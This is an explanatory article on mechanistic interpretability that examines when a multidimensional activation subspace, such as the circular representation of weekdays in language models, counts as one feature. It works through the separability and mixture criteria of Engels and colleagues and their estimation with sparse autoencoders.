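# When does a multidimensional subspace of a neural network count as a single feature?

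## What does it mean to call several dimensions one feature?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by working out what those numbers represent and how later layers use them. It usually does this in terms of features. A feature is a function of the input that the network represents in its internal numbers, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers have mostly assumed that each feature occupies a single direction in the space of possible internal states, but some features seem to need two or more dimensions. The standard example is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in order around a circle. But any two-dimensional pattern can also be described as two one-dimensional patterns, so researchers need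 a rule for deciding whether to count such a pattern as one feature or two.

### Vectors, directions and subspaces

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position for a given input. Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the geometry is the same as with three entries, where a vector such as (3, 4, 5) is a point in ordinary space. A direction is a vector of length one, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0). The inner product measures how far an activation vector extends along a direction. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, which in this example gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 = 5.

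A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane. Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps the part that lies inside the subspace and drops the rest. For example, if a vector's first two entries give a position on the floor of a room and the third gives the height above it, the projection of (3, 4, 5) onto the floor is (3, 4, 0).

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the next most variation, and so on. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to activations from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that tracks the number of characters since the last line break. They averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components captured 95% of the variation, so the 150 averages lie almost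 entirely in a six-dimensional subspace.

PCA cannot return more directions than the vectors have entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a much larger dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of just a few of them. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the number of directions used. One such direction in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it steers the model's text towards the bridge.

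The last tool is mutual information, a statistical measure of how much you learn about one quantity by knowing another. It is defined as I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Two separate coin tosses have a mutual information of zero bits, while a fair coin toss and a photograph of its result have one bit.

### The linear representation hypothesis

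The idea that directions carry meaning is older than large language models. In word embeddings, the vectors that earlier systems assigned to words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea its current form, the linear representation hypothesis. On their definition a representation is linear if each feature has its own direction Wᵢ, and features present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on produce the activation vector

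x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Suppose "French" has the direction (1, 0, 0) and "question" has the direction (0, 1, 0). A French question with strengths 2 and 3 then has the vector (2, 3, 0), and its inner product with each direction recovers the corresponding strength. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, state the hypothesis the same way and note that the inner products still recover the strengths approximately when the directions are only nearly perpendicular.

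It is reasonable to expect networks to represent features linearly, because most of their computation consists of linear operations and a neuron in the next layer can therefore pick out such a feature in one step. The hypothesis requires only the step from features to activations to be linear. The features themselves can be, and usually are, complicated nonlinear functions of the input.

The answer therefore depends on what one takes the features to be. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple read-outs fitted to activations, told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when fitted to tell "my piece" from "your piece". The network had represented the board linearly, but not in the terms that the researchers first tried.

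Superposition is the proposal that networks store many more than *d* features in a space of *d* dimensions by giving them directions that are almost perpendicular. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with *d*. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with one another. When Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions, and each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network placed them at the corners of a pentagon. With directions of length one, a feature of strength 1 then also registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and as −0.81 on the other two. If features are rare, this interference seldom matters much, and a later nonlinear step can filter out some of it.

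By 2024 much of the field had adopted this picture as a working assumption. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They also distinguish a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is very hard to refute because its defenders can treat any counterexample as an exception it allows.

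### One-dimensional and linear are different claims

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle. They presented this as a challenge to the claim that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines.

An early version of their work prompted a correction from Chris Olah, one of the people behind the 2022 definition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that the definition had run two claims together. One is that features are one-dimensional objects. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which comes down to two properties:

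- **Composition as addition:** the network represents two features together by adding their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling:** a stronger presence of a feature is a longer vector in the same direction.

A circular feature can be both scaled and added to other features. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal steps around a circle, so that Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). Doubling Tuesday's vector gives (1.25, 1.56), which has the same angle and so still represents Tuesday, only more strongly. Each day is a ray from the origin, and moving from one day to the next changes the angle. Adding an unrelated feature perpendicular to the plane changes neither coordinate.

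The circle can't represent two days at once. Monday plus Wednesday gives (0.78, 0.97), which points exactly at Tuesday. Composition as addition concerns sums of different features, so this doesn't violate it if the weekday is a single feature with seven possible values, though it would be severe interference if the days were seven features.

Olah thought the second claim, that features add and scale, was much the deeper one. If some features turn out to be multidimensional, most interpretability work can adapt with little change, but if features do not add and scale, basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights become open again. Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction. Their features are "linear" because they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and "non-linear" only because that subspace has more than one dimension. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation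 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, reach the same conclusion from geometry. An invertible linear map takes lines to lines and planes to planes, so linearity gives no reason to favour lines over planes.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that the field still has no consensus on how to formulate the hypothesis. Its experiments suggest that circles of months can arise when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional, in which case the circle would not be a counterexample even to the first claim. It also describes "value-coding" features, which store a coordinate as a number along a direction and so fit poorly with the second claim. Latitude would be an example if a network stores it this way. Doubling the vector for 20° north would give the vector for 40° north, which represents a different latitude rather than a stronger presence of 20° north. Scaling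 in Olah's sense is therefore a separate property from being one-dimensional, since the circle can have it and latitude stored this way would not.

### Features with several numbers

Engels and colleagues define a *d*-dimensional feature as a function **f** from a subset of the possible inputs to lists of *d* numbers. The feature is active on that subset and undefined elsewhere. For example, a function from number words to their values is a one-dimensional feature, and a function from the seven weekday names to seven points on a circle is a two-dimensional feature.

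With this definition they rewrite the superposition hypothesis. In the one-dimensional version, the activation vector for an input *t* is

**x**(t) = Σᵢ **v**ᵢ fᵢ(t),

where each fᵢ(t) is a single number, equal to zero when the feature is inactive, and each **v**ᵢ is a direction. The multidimensional version reads

**x**(t) = Σᵢ **V**ᵢ **f**ᵢ(t).

Now **f**ᵢ(t) is a short list of numbers, and **V**ᵢ is a matrix that maps the list into a subspace of activation space. An activation vector is a sum of contributions from many features, few of them active at a time, and each feature is confined to its own small subspace. The subspaces must be almost perpendicular, so that no direction in one has an inner product above a small δ with any direction in another.

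Higher-dimensional features take up more of a network's activation space. Engels and colleagues proved that a network can still fit exponentially many of them, but the exponent in their guaranteed minimum is inversely proportional to the square of the features' dimension. Going from one dimension to two therefore cuts the exponent to a quarter. Their upper bound is far higher, so the true reduction in how many features fit might be much smaller.

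The new formula alone does not distinguish a two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional ones. If **V** has the columns **v**₁ and **v**₂, then **V** **f**(t) is **v**₁f₁(t) + **v**₂f₂(t), a sum of two one-dimensional features. Conversely, any two one-dimensional features that are active on the same inputs can be written as a two-dimensional feature by pairing their values. The hypothesis gets its content from the added requirement that the features in the sum be irreducible, meaning that no allowed change of axes splits them into simpler ones. Whether a multidimensional feature counts as one feature therefore depends on how a split is defined.

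### Two planes

A network might arrange cities on a plane in activation space by latitude and longitude, or arrange the days of the week around a circle. The first case is realistic, since probes have recovered both latitude and longitude linearly from Llama 2. A position in either arrangement takes two numbers to describe, but most people would say that the map holds two features and the circle holds one. Although latitude and longitude nearly always occur together, Engels and colleagues treat them as independent and therefore doubt that the pair is a single feature. On the circle, the coordinates constrain each other. If the first coordinate is 0.62, the day is Tuesday or Sunday, and the second coordinate can only be 0.78 or −0.78.

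Having two coordinates does not settle whether a plane holds one feature or two, because any plane can be described by infinitely many pairs of axes. Turning the map's axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates "how far north-east" and "how far north-west". These describe every city's location just as well, though they seem like mixtures of features rather than features. Elhage and colleagues similarly felt that "cat" and "car" are features and "cat + car" is a mixture, but admitted that they had no satisfactory definition of a feature to support this. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. That definition makes every feature one-dimensional, because a neuron outputs a single number.

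The network's own axes do not help here. Both planes would typically lie in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Multiplying this vector by any invertible matrix, and undoing the change in the weights that follow, gives a model with different axes that computes exactly the same outputs. Other parts of a transformer, such as its MLP layers, do have special axes, because a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. This makes the single entry, or neuron, a natural candidate for a feature. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs supply.

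A linear probe can read out a feature along one direction even when the feature occupies several dimensions. In the character-counting study, a linear probe recovered the count almost perfectly (R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect), even though the counts lie along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional subspace. The feature has one dimension if we measure along the curve, but six if we count the dimensions of the flat space that contains it.

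Olah offered two tentative signs for distinguishing a multidimensional feature from a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together. The first is continuity. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, for example, the space between the days has meaning too. The second is whether a particular set of one-dimensional features is an especially natural way to describe the whole.

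### What depends on the count

Whether several dimensions count as one feature determines what a dictionary of features should list. An ordinary SAE lists directions, and it tends to cover a circle with many of them, each active on a small arc. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built dictionaries whose entries are whole subspaces. Their penalty depends only on how strongly a subspace is active, not on the axes chosen within it. According to *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), a whole colour circle "can switch on as one atom". *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a similar design.

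Fel and colleagues tested their dictionaries on artificial data made by adding up known curves and surfaces. The dictionaries recovered 93–97% of the variation in each component, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. This shows the method can find multidimensional features where they exist. The evidence from a real network is less direct. On activations from the vision model DINOv3, grouping directions into subspaces gave a more compact description than single directions did, and the resulting concepts typically had two to four dimensions.

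Interventions, in which a researcher changes part of an activation vector while the network runs and watches the output, raise the same issue in a more practical form. On the map plane, it makes sense to increase the latitude and leave the longitude alone, which moves the city north. On the weekday circle, if a researcher tries to turn Monday, at (1, 0), into Wednesday, at (−0.22, 0.97), but changes only the first coordinate, the result is (−0.22, 0), a short vector that points between Thursday and Friday. Some methods search automatically for the subspace to change, but Lee and colleagues point out that in one widely used technique, distributed alignment search, the researcher fixes the number of dimensions beforehand, so the search can't determine that number.

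A circuit diagram shows which internal variables a network computes and from what, so researchers drawing one must decide what to treat as a single variable. Gurnee and colleagues could draw the character count as ten SAE features, each active over its own range of counts, or as one curve that later layers rotate and compare with another. They consider the two descriptions equivalent in this case. However, the ten-feature version split the computation into many small pieces and interactions, which they call a "complexity tax" on the explanation, while the curve made the comparison with the line's width easier to follow. To draw the curve, though, they first had to know which quantity to look for. Engels and colleagues raise the more basic concern that, if some features are multidimensional, single SAE features may be the wrong variables for explaining what a model computes.

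## When can a subspace be split into simpler features?

Engels and colleagues define this statistically. A feature can be split if some choice of axes divides the distribution of its values, over the inputs on which it is active, into two simpler parts. The definition does not depend on how later layers use those values.

### The definition

Let **f** be a feature with *d* dimensions. The definition allows changes of axes of the form

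**f** → **R** **f** + **c** = (**a**, **b**).

The matrix **R** can rotate or reflect the space but can't stretch or skew it, and **c** is a fixed shift. The first *k* of the new coordinates form the part **a**, and the remaining *d* − *k* form the part **b**. In a plane, each part is a single number. The feature is reducible if at least one such change of axes gives a distribution p(**a**, **b**) that meets either of two conditions. The first is that the feature is separable, meaning that its two parts are statistically independent:

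p(**a**, **b**) = p(**a**) p(**b**).

The second is that the feature is a mixture of two disjoint cases, one of which occupies fewer dimensions:

p(**a**, **b**) = w p₁(**a**) δ(**b**) + (1 − w) p₂(**a**, **b**), with 0 < w < 1.

δ(**b**) is a distribution with all its probability at **b** = 0. In a plane, this means a share w of the feature's values lies exactly on a straight line and the rest lies off it.

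A feature is irreducible if it fails both conditions for every rotation and every shift, so a single rotation and shift that meets either condition proves it reducible. Checking every case is manageable in a plane, because independence depends only on the angle of the axes, and a quarter-turn just swaps them. The shift matters only for the mixture condition, where it allows the line to lie anywhere in the plane.

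The definition must include only inputs on which the feature is active, because otherwise every rare feature would be a mixture. Weekday names, for example, are rare in ordinary text. If the definition counted all other words as points at the origin, nearly all of the probability would be at that one point.

### Why there are two conditions

The first version of the paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024), explains the reasoning in an appendix. The aim was to find representations that "describe an object or concept in a way that fundamentally takes multiple dimensions". Two kinds of representation can occupy a plane without meeting that description.

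Some features occur together but describe different things, as latitude and longitude do. The separable condition is there to exclude such pairs.

A Gaussian, or normal, distribution is always separable. Suppose its two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that the points form a tilted oval cloud. On these axes the coordinates share 0.74 bits of mutual information. Turning the axes by 45 degrees lines them up with the length and width of the cloud. The variances become 1.8 and 0.2, the correlation vanishes, and for a Gaussian that is enough to make the coordinates independent. (If the cloud is perfectly round, every angle works equally well.)

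The mixture condition is meant to exclude features that share a plane but never occur together. Engels and colleagues reason that if a concept needs a plane, its values should spread out through the plane, and that a line where many values are concentrated is probably a separate, lower-dimensional feature. In a simple example from *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of reading notes on this literature, a supposed two-dimensional feature uses mostly one direction on 60% of its inputs and mostly a perpendicular direction on the other 40%. The coordinate along the second direction is then close to zero 60% of the time.

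Engels and colleagues give a one-hot code for dog breeds as an example of a mixture. Each breed has its own coordinate, which is 1 for that breed and 0 for the others. With three breeds, the values are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the breeds are equally common, two-thirds of the values lie in the plane where the third coordinate is zero, and the remaining third lies outside it.

### Squares, heptagons and dodecagons

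The separable condition is easy to check by hand when a feature has a few equally likely values. The entropy H(a) is the average number of bits needed to specify a quantity *a*, which is log₂ n for *n* equally likely values. Mutual information is then

I(a; b) = H(a) + H(b) − H(a, b).

Rotating the axes keeps the points distinct, so H(a, b) stays at log₂ n. But two points can share a value on a single axis, which lowers H(a) or H(b). To minimize the mutual information, we therefore look for axes on which as many points as possible share values.

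A network might place the four seasons at the corners of a square, with spring at (1, 1), summer at (−1, 1), autumn at (−1, −1) and winter at (1, −1). Each coordinate takes two equally likely values, so its entropy is 1 bit. The full position has an entropy of 2 bits, so the mutual information between the coordinates is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. Knowing that the first coordinate is 1 narrows the season to winter or spring, but doesn't help predict the second coordinate. If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, the mutual information would be 1 bit, and at other angles between 0 and 90 degrees it would be 2 bits. The definition requires only one pair of axes with zero mutual information, so the square is separable.

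Now take the seven weekdays on a regular heptagon, with Monday at (1, 0). On the first axis, Monday has a value of its own, while Tuesday shares one with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. The entropy of the first coordinate is

(1/7) log₂ 7 + (6/7) log₂ (7/2) = 1.950 bits.

The second coordinate is different for every day, so it has the full log₂ 7 = 2.807 bits and determines the first coordinate completely. The mutual information is 1.950 + 2.807 − 2.807 = 1.950 bits. No other angle gives a lower value, because an axis pairs up the days only if it is a line of symmetry of the heptagon, and a heptagon has no two lines of symmetry at right angles.

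A dodecagon, the natural shape for the twelve months, has perpendicular lines of symmetry. The mutual information between the coordinates is lowest when the axes pass midway between neighbouring months. Each coordinate then takes six values, each shared by two months, so it has log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits of entropy, and the mutual information is 2.585 + 2.585 − 3.585 = 1.585 bits. Axes that pass through the months themselves give 1.918 bits.

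| Arrangement | Bits to specify the point | First axis | Second axis | Smallest mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (4 points) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Heptagon (7 points) | 2.807 | 1.950 | 2.807 | 1.950 |
| Dodecagon (12 points) | 3.585 | 2.585 | 2.585 | 1.585 |

A cycle of four values splits into two independent features, but cycles of seven and twelve don't. The heptagon fails mainly because it has a prime number of points. If two parts are independent, every value of one must occur with every value of the other, so the points have to form a rectangular grid. The only grid with seven points is a single row, so any seven distinct points in a plane fail the separable condition unless they lie on a line. Twelve points could form a three-by-four grid, so the dodecagon's failure depends on how its points are arranged.

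The raw number of bits doesn't measure roundness. The heptagon scores higher than the dodecagon, although the dodecagon is closer to a circle. For regular polygons with *n* corners, where *n* is divisible by four, the minimum is log₂(n/4) bits, which grows without limit as *n* increases.

The square also shows that a purely statistical definition leaves out how a network might compute with the features. The definition counts the seasons as two features because their coordinates are independent. But moving on by one season is a quarter-turn, which takes the point (a, b) to (−b, a). The new first coordinate depends on the old second one, and the new second on the old first, so a network that worked out the next season this way couldn't update either feature on its own.

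### The dimension of the plane and the dimension of the curve

The weekday circle, like the character-count curve, has fewer dimensions than the flat space that contains it. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) calls the dimension of the curve the intrinsic dimension and that of the flat space the embedding dimension. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of two. The *d* in Engels and colleagues' definition is the embedding dimension, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* also uses the embedding dimension for its subspaces.

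An irreducible two-dimensional feature can therefore represent just one quantity. Suppose a network stores a number *t* between 0 and 2 as the point (t, t²). These points lie on a parabola, so no line contains more than two of them, and the feature is not a mixture. It isn't separable either, because the points don't fill a rectangle or form a grid on any axes. Under the exact definition, it is an irreducible two-dimensional feature, even though *t* alone describes it completely. Reducing it to *t* would require straightening the curve, and the definition allows only rotations and shifts.

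Ordinary network operations can bend a line in this way. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero. For example, the points (*t*, *t* − 1), with *t* again between 0 and 2, lie on a straight line. After ReLU, the points with *t* below 1 become (*t*, 0) and the others stay the same. The result is a line with a corner, which needs two dimensions. Only half of it lies on the horizontal axis, so this version is a mixture. The definition splits one quantity into two features if the bend is sharp, but not if it is smooth.

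Neighbouring points on a curve have nearly parallel activation vectors, which makes them hard to tell apart. Olah suggested in the Anthropic update that a network might bend the curve through extra dimensions to keep them distinct. If so, the small variations left after the first few principal components could be essential to the representation, even though they look like noise.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a stricter condition for a feature to need all its dimensions. Its proofs assume that the feature's values at a given strength include a whole patch of neighbouring directions in the subspace. In a plane the patch is an arc, so a continuous circle qualifies but seven separate points don't. In six dimensions the patch must be five-dimensional, so a single curve such as the character-count curve would not qualify.

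### Why the exact mixture condition decides so little

The heptagon is not separable, but it is a mixture. A vertical line through Monday, at (1, 0), contains one-seventh of the values, and the other six days lie to its left, which is enough to meet the condition. A line through Monday and Tuesday would contain two-sevenths.

The same construction works for any finite set of two or more exact points. Only finitely many lines through a given point pass through another point in the set, so some line passes through that point alone. Under the exact definition, every multidimensional feature with finitely many exact values is therefore reducible, however much mutual information its coordinates share (1.95 bits for the heptagon).

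A continuous circle, by contrast, is irreducible. If the values are spread evenly around the circumference, any line crosses the circle in at most two points, and the probability that a value falls exactly on either is zero, so the circle is not a mixture. It is also not separable. The answer for the weekdays would then depend on whether the model also uses the arcs between the days.

Engels and colleagues acknowledged that their weekday points cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. Their definition doesn't require continuity, but they thought continuity would strengthen the case for a single feature. To look for it, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The first moved the activation towards Sunday and the second towards Tuesday, as one would expect if the arcs between neighbouring days represented the time of day.

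In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined this evidence more closely, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They combined 22 clock times with the seven days and found the same kind of shift, but it was never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of a similar size. Moving the activation halfway towards the next or previous day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the weekday plane, along the direction that separated late from early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. This is good evidence that the model represents the time of day somewhere other than on the arcs.

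Prompts that left the day uncertain did not fill the arcs between days either. When a prompt was evenly split between two days, as in "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation usually stayed in the direction of one day and moved 21–27% closer to the centre. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe the weekdays as seven spokes. Seven perfectly thin spokes would still be a mixture, because the line along Monday's spoke touches the other six only at the centre. Gupta and colleagues also point out that weekdays are naturally discrete, and they did not test continuous concepts such as colour.

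Real activations never form perfectly thin lines or exact points. Gupta and colleagues measured how widely the activations for each day scattered within the weekday plane, using short excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. The scatter was 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. Much of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Once that shift was removed, the activations formed seven distinct clusters, but a scatter of 0.23 of the radius remained.

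If this kind of noise spreads the values continuously in every direction, nothing meets the exact mixture condition any more, because the probability of a value landing exactly on any given line is zero. The seven weekdays, the dog breeds, and two unrelated features that never occur together all stop counting as mixtures, even if the scatter is only one millionth of the radius. The main exception is a representation that contains exact zeros. For example, when only one of the dictionary elements in a group is active, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction from that group lies exactly on one line.

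The exact mixture condition is thus too loose for clean points and too strict for noisy ones. Exact separability is more robust to noise. If independent Gaussian noise has the same strength in every direction, the square remains separable and the heptagon remains inseparable. But exact independence is still a demanding condition for real data. If spring makes up 40% of mentions of the seasons and the other three make up 20% each, the coordinates along the square's best axes share about 0.02 bits of mutual information. The feature is then no longer separable, although hardly anything has changed in practice. The latitude and longitude of cities are not independent either, because oceans rule out many combinations.

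Engels and colleagues therefore replaced both conditions with scores. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information over all rotations, so the uneven seasons count as almost separable. Their mixture index is the largest share of values that fits within a thin band around a line. The band can include points that noise has moved off the line, and one day in seven counts as only a small share. With these scores, the definition no longer gives a yes-or-no answer. Researchers have to decide how thin the band should be and which scores count as low, and Engels and colleagues concede that the resulting degree of reducibility is "possibly subjective".

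## How are the tests run on real models, and what did they find?

Engels and colleagues designed both scores so that a program could estimate them from a cloud of points. They scored 1,000 candidate features in the language model GPT-2 small and inspected about 2,000 more in Mistral 7B by eye. The circles for days, months and years ranked near the top in GPT-2, but so did several clusters that the researchers could not interpret.

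### Estimating the separability index

The separability index of a feature **f** is

S(**f**) = min I(**a**; **b**),

where the minimum runs over all the rotations and splits that the definition allows. In a plane only the angle matters, so Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles, estimate the mutual information at each, and keep the lowest value.

To make the estimate, they centre the cloud, rescale it so that its coordinates have an average variance of 1, and clip it to a square from −3 to 3 on both axes. They divide the square into a 40-by-40 grid and compute the share of points in each cell. They then use these shares as the probabilities in the formula for mutual information.

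The result depends partly on the grid. If the points lie exactly on a continuous circle, the true mutual information is infinite, because one coordinate determines the other up to its sign. The grid gives a finite number instead, but halving the width of the cells adds about one bit. (Each coordinate's entropy rises by one bit, while the entropy of the position on the curve rises by only one bit in total.)

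Small samples also push the estimate up. When a few hundred cells share 1,000 points, some cells are empty and others crowded by chance, and this unevenness looks like dependence. For two independent coordinates spread evenly over a square, the true mutual information is zero, but the grid estimate would be roughly 0.4 bits with 1,000 points and less than 0.04 bits with 10,000. An error of 0.4 bits is large, since Engels and colleagues read toy features with less than 0.5 bits as "likely separable". Their procedure doesn't correct for this error, so a cluster that is active on few inputs gets a higher score than an equally separable cluster that is active on many.

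### Estimating the mixture index

The mixture index is

M(**f**) = max P( |**v** · **f** + c| < ε √E[(**v** · **f** + c)²] ),

where the maximum runs over all directions **v** and shifts c. In a plane, each choice of **v** and c defines a line. If **v** has length one, |**v** · **f** + c| is a point's distance from that line, and the square root is the typical (root-mean-square) distance over all the points. The index is therefore the largest share of points that lie closer to some line than ε times the typical distance. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1.

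A small shift of the line usually leaves the number of points inside the band unchanged, so the count gives a search program little guidance. The researchers therefore soften the edges of the band, so that a point near an edge counts as partly inside. They adjust **v** and c by gradient descent for 10,000 steps, sharpening the edges as they go, and then do a final count in which each point is either inside or outside. Gradient descent can find a band that is better than similar bands but not the best overall. The estimate is then too low, and the feature looks less like a mixture than it is.

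The ideal mixture index is easy to calculate for simple shapes, such as a continuous circle of radius 1. For a line through the centre, the typical distance is √½, or 0.707, so the band extends 0.071 to either side and contains only 4.5% of the circle. A band around a line further out can contain more, because the circle runs nearly parallel to the line there. If the line is a distance m from the centre, the typical distance from it is √(½ + m²). The best band just touches the outer edge of the circle, at m = 0.887. Its edges are 0.773 and 1 from the centre, and it contains an arc of 78.7 degrees, so the mixture index is 78.7/360, or 0.219.

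On a dodecagon of the same radius, the best band holds three neighbouring corners. Along the band's direction, the middle corner is at 1 and the other two are at 0.866, so they span 0.134 and fit in the band, which is 0.23 wide there. Four neighbouring corners span at least 0.259, but the band there is only 0.22 wide, so the index is 3/12, or 0.25. On a heptagon, two corners always fit because a line passes through both, but three span at least 0.377, which is too wide to fit, so the index is 2/7, or 0.286.

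| Shape | Mixture index | Separability index (bits) | (1 − mixture) × separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussian cloud | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
| Continuous circle | 0.219 | depends on the grid | depends on the grid |
| Dodecagon | 0.250 | 1.585 | 1.19 |
| Heptagon | 0.286 | 1.950 | 1.39 |
| Square | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the combined score Engels and colleagues used to rank their clusters. They needed both indices because a shapeless Gaussian cloud scores better on the mixture index than any of the circles in the table, and only its separability index shows that it is not a single feature.

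The researchers set no cut-off for either index. They describe one synthetic feature with 17.8% of its points in the band as unlikely to be a mixture, and another with 25.9% as "likely a mixture". By that standard, a perfect circle would be borderline and a perfect heptagon would probably be a mixture. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing features than for passing or failing them.

### From a dictionary to a ranking

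The search begins with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and relies on its tendency to cover a circle with many directions. Two directions would be enough, but the SAE would then need both for almost every point, and its training penalises that. Engels and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data, where an SAE with two dictionary elements used both on every point of a circle, while an SAE with ten spread them around the circumference.

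Neighbouring elements on such a circle point in similar directions, so the researchers group dictionary elements by cosine similarity. This is the inner product of two vectors of length one, and it equals 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. However, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that cosine similarity can miss groups of elements that together describe a curve.

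For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues took the roughly 25,000 elements of an existing SAE for layer 7 and divided them into 1,000 clusters by spectral clustering, which uses the similarity between every pair of elements. This was impractical for the Mistral 7B SAE, which had 65,536 elements, so they linked each element to its two most similar elements, removed any link with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This produced about 2,700 clusters in layer 8, each with between 2 and 1,000 elements.

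Links between neighbours can join a whole circle of elements into one cluster, even though elements on opposite sides point in opposite directions. Six evenly spaced elements are 60 degrees apart, so neighbours have a similarity of exactly 0.5 and stay linked. With only five, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.31, so the circle would break up into single elements. When the researchers varied the threshold, low values merged everything into one cluster and high values isolated every element. The weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide range in between. They could run this check only because they already knew which cluster to look for.

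To isolate one cluster's contribution, the program next runs the SAE on a large set of activation vectors, sets all elements outside the cluster to zero, and adds up the rest. It skips inputs on which no element of the cluster is active. The resulting points come from the SAE's reconstruction, which can differ from the model's own activations.

Finally, the program applies principal component analysis to these points and projects them onto up to four planes, formed by components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. It computes both indices in each plane and averages each index across planes. On artificial data with two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space, the clustering and reconstruction steps recovered both circles almost exactly, though the researchers had told the clustering method to look for two groups.

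### What the search found

Engels and colleagues looked at plots of about 500 of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters and picked out three as circles: the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century. They then ranked all 1,000 clusters in two ways to see where these three stood. One ranking used the product in the table above. The other sorted the clusters by each index separately and scored each cluster by the minimum of its two positions.

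| GPT-2 cluster | Rank by product | Rank by minimum position |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 9 | 8 |
| Months | 28 | 105 |
| Years | 15 | 12 |

These ranks are far better than chance. If the scores had nothing to do with the circles, all three would land in the top 28 about twice in 100,000 tries, and in the top 105 about once in 1,000. So the scores pick up something that the researchers also saw in the plots. But this test only checks whether the scores detect circles that people have already recognised, so it gives little evidence about whether a high-scoring cluster is usually a real multidimensional feature.

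The months dropped from 28th to 105th in the ranking when the researchers combined the same two indices differently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the indices is only one of many ways to produce a ranking, and the definition gives no reason to prefer it.

For Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 clusters by eye. Only the days and months stood out as interesting and clearly irreducible. Both circles included words missing from the GPT-2 versions. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons lay among the months, with "winter" between December and January. So in Mistral, at least some words with intermediate meanings lie between the positions of the days or months, even though the days themselves form tight clusters.

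### The clusters that scored higher

The 28 clusters with the highest product scores included the three circles and 25 others, and eight clusters ranked above the weekdays. Engels and colleagues plotted the highest-ranked clusters, coloured the points by token (the word or word fragment the model was processing), and found clear patterns in all of them. In two clusters, one for "such" and one for "B", the points were also partly grouped by the token that came next. The researchers suggest that these two clusters might partly represent the model's predictions about the following text, but they do not claim to have shown this.

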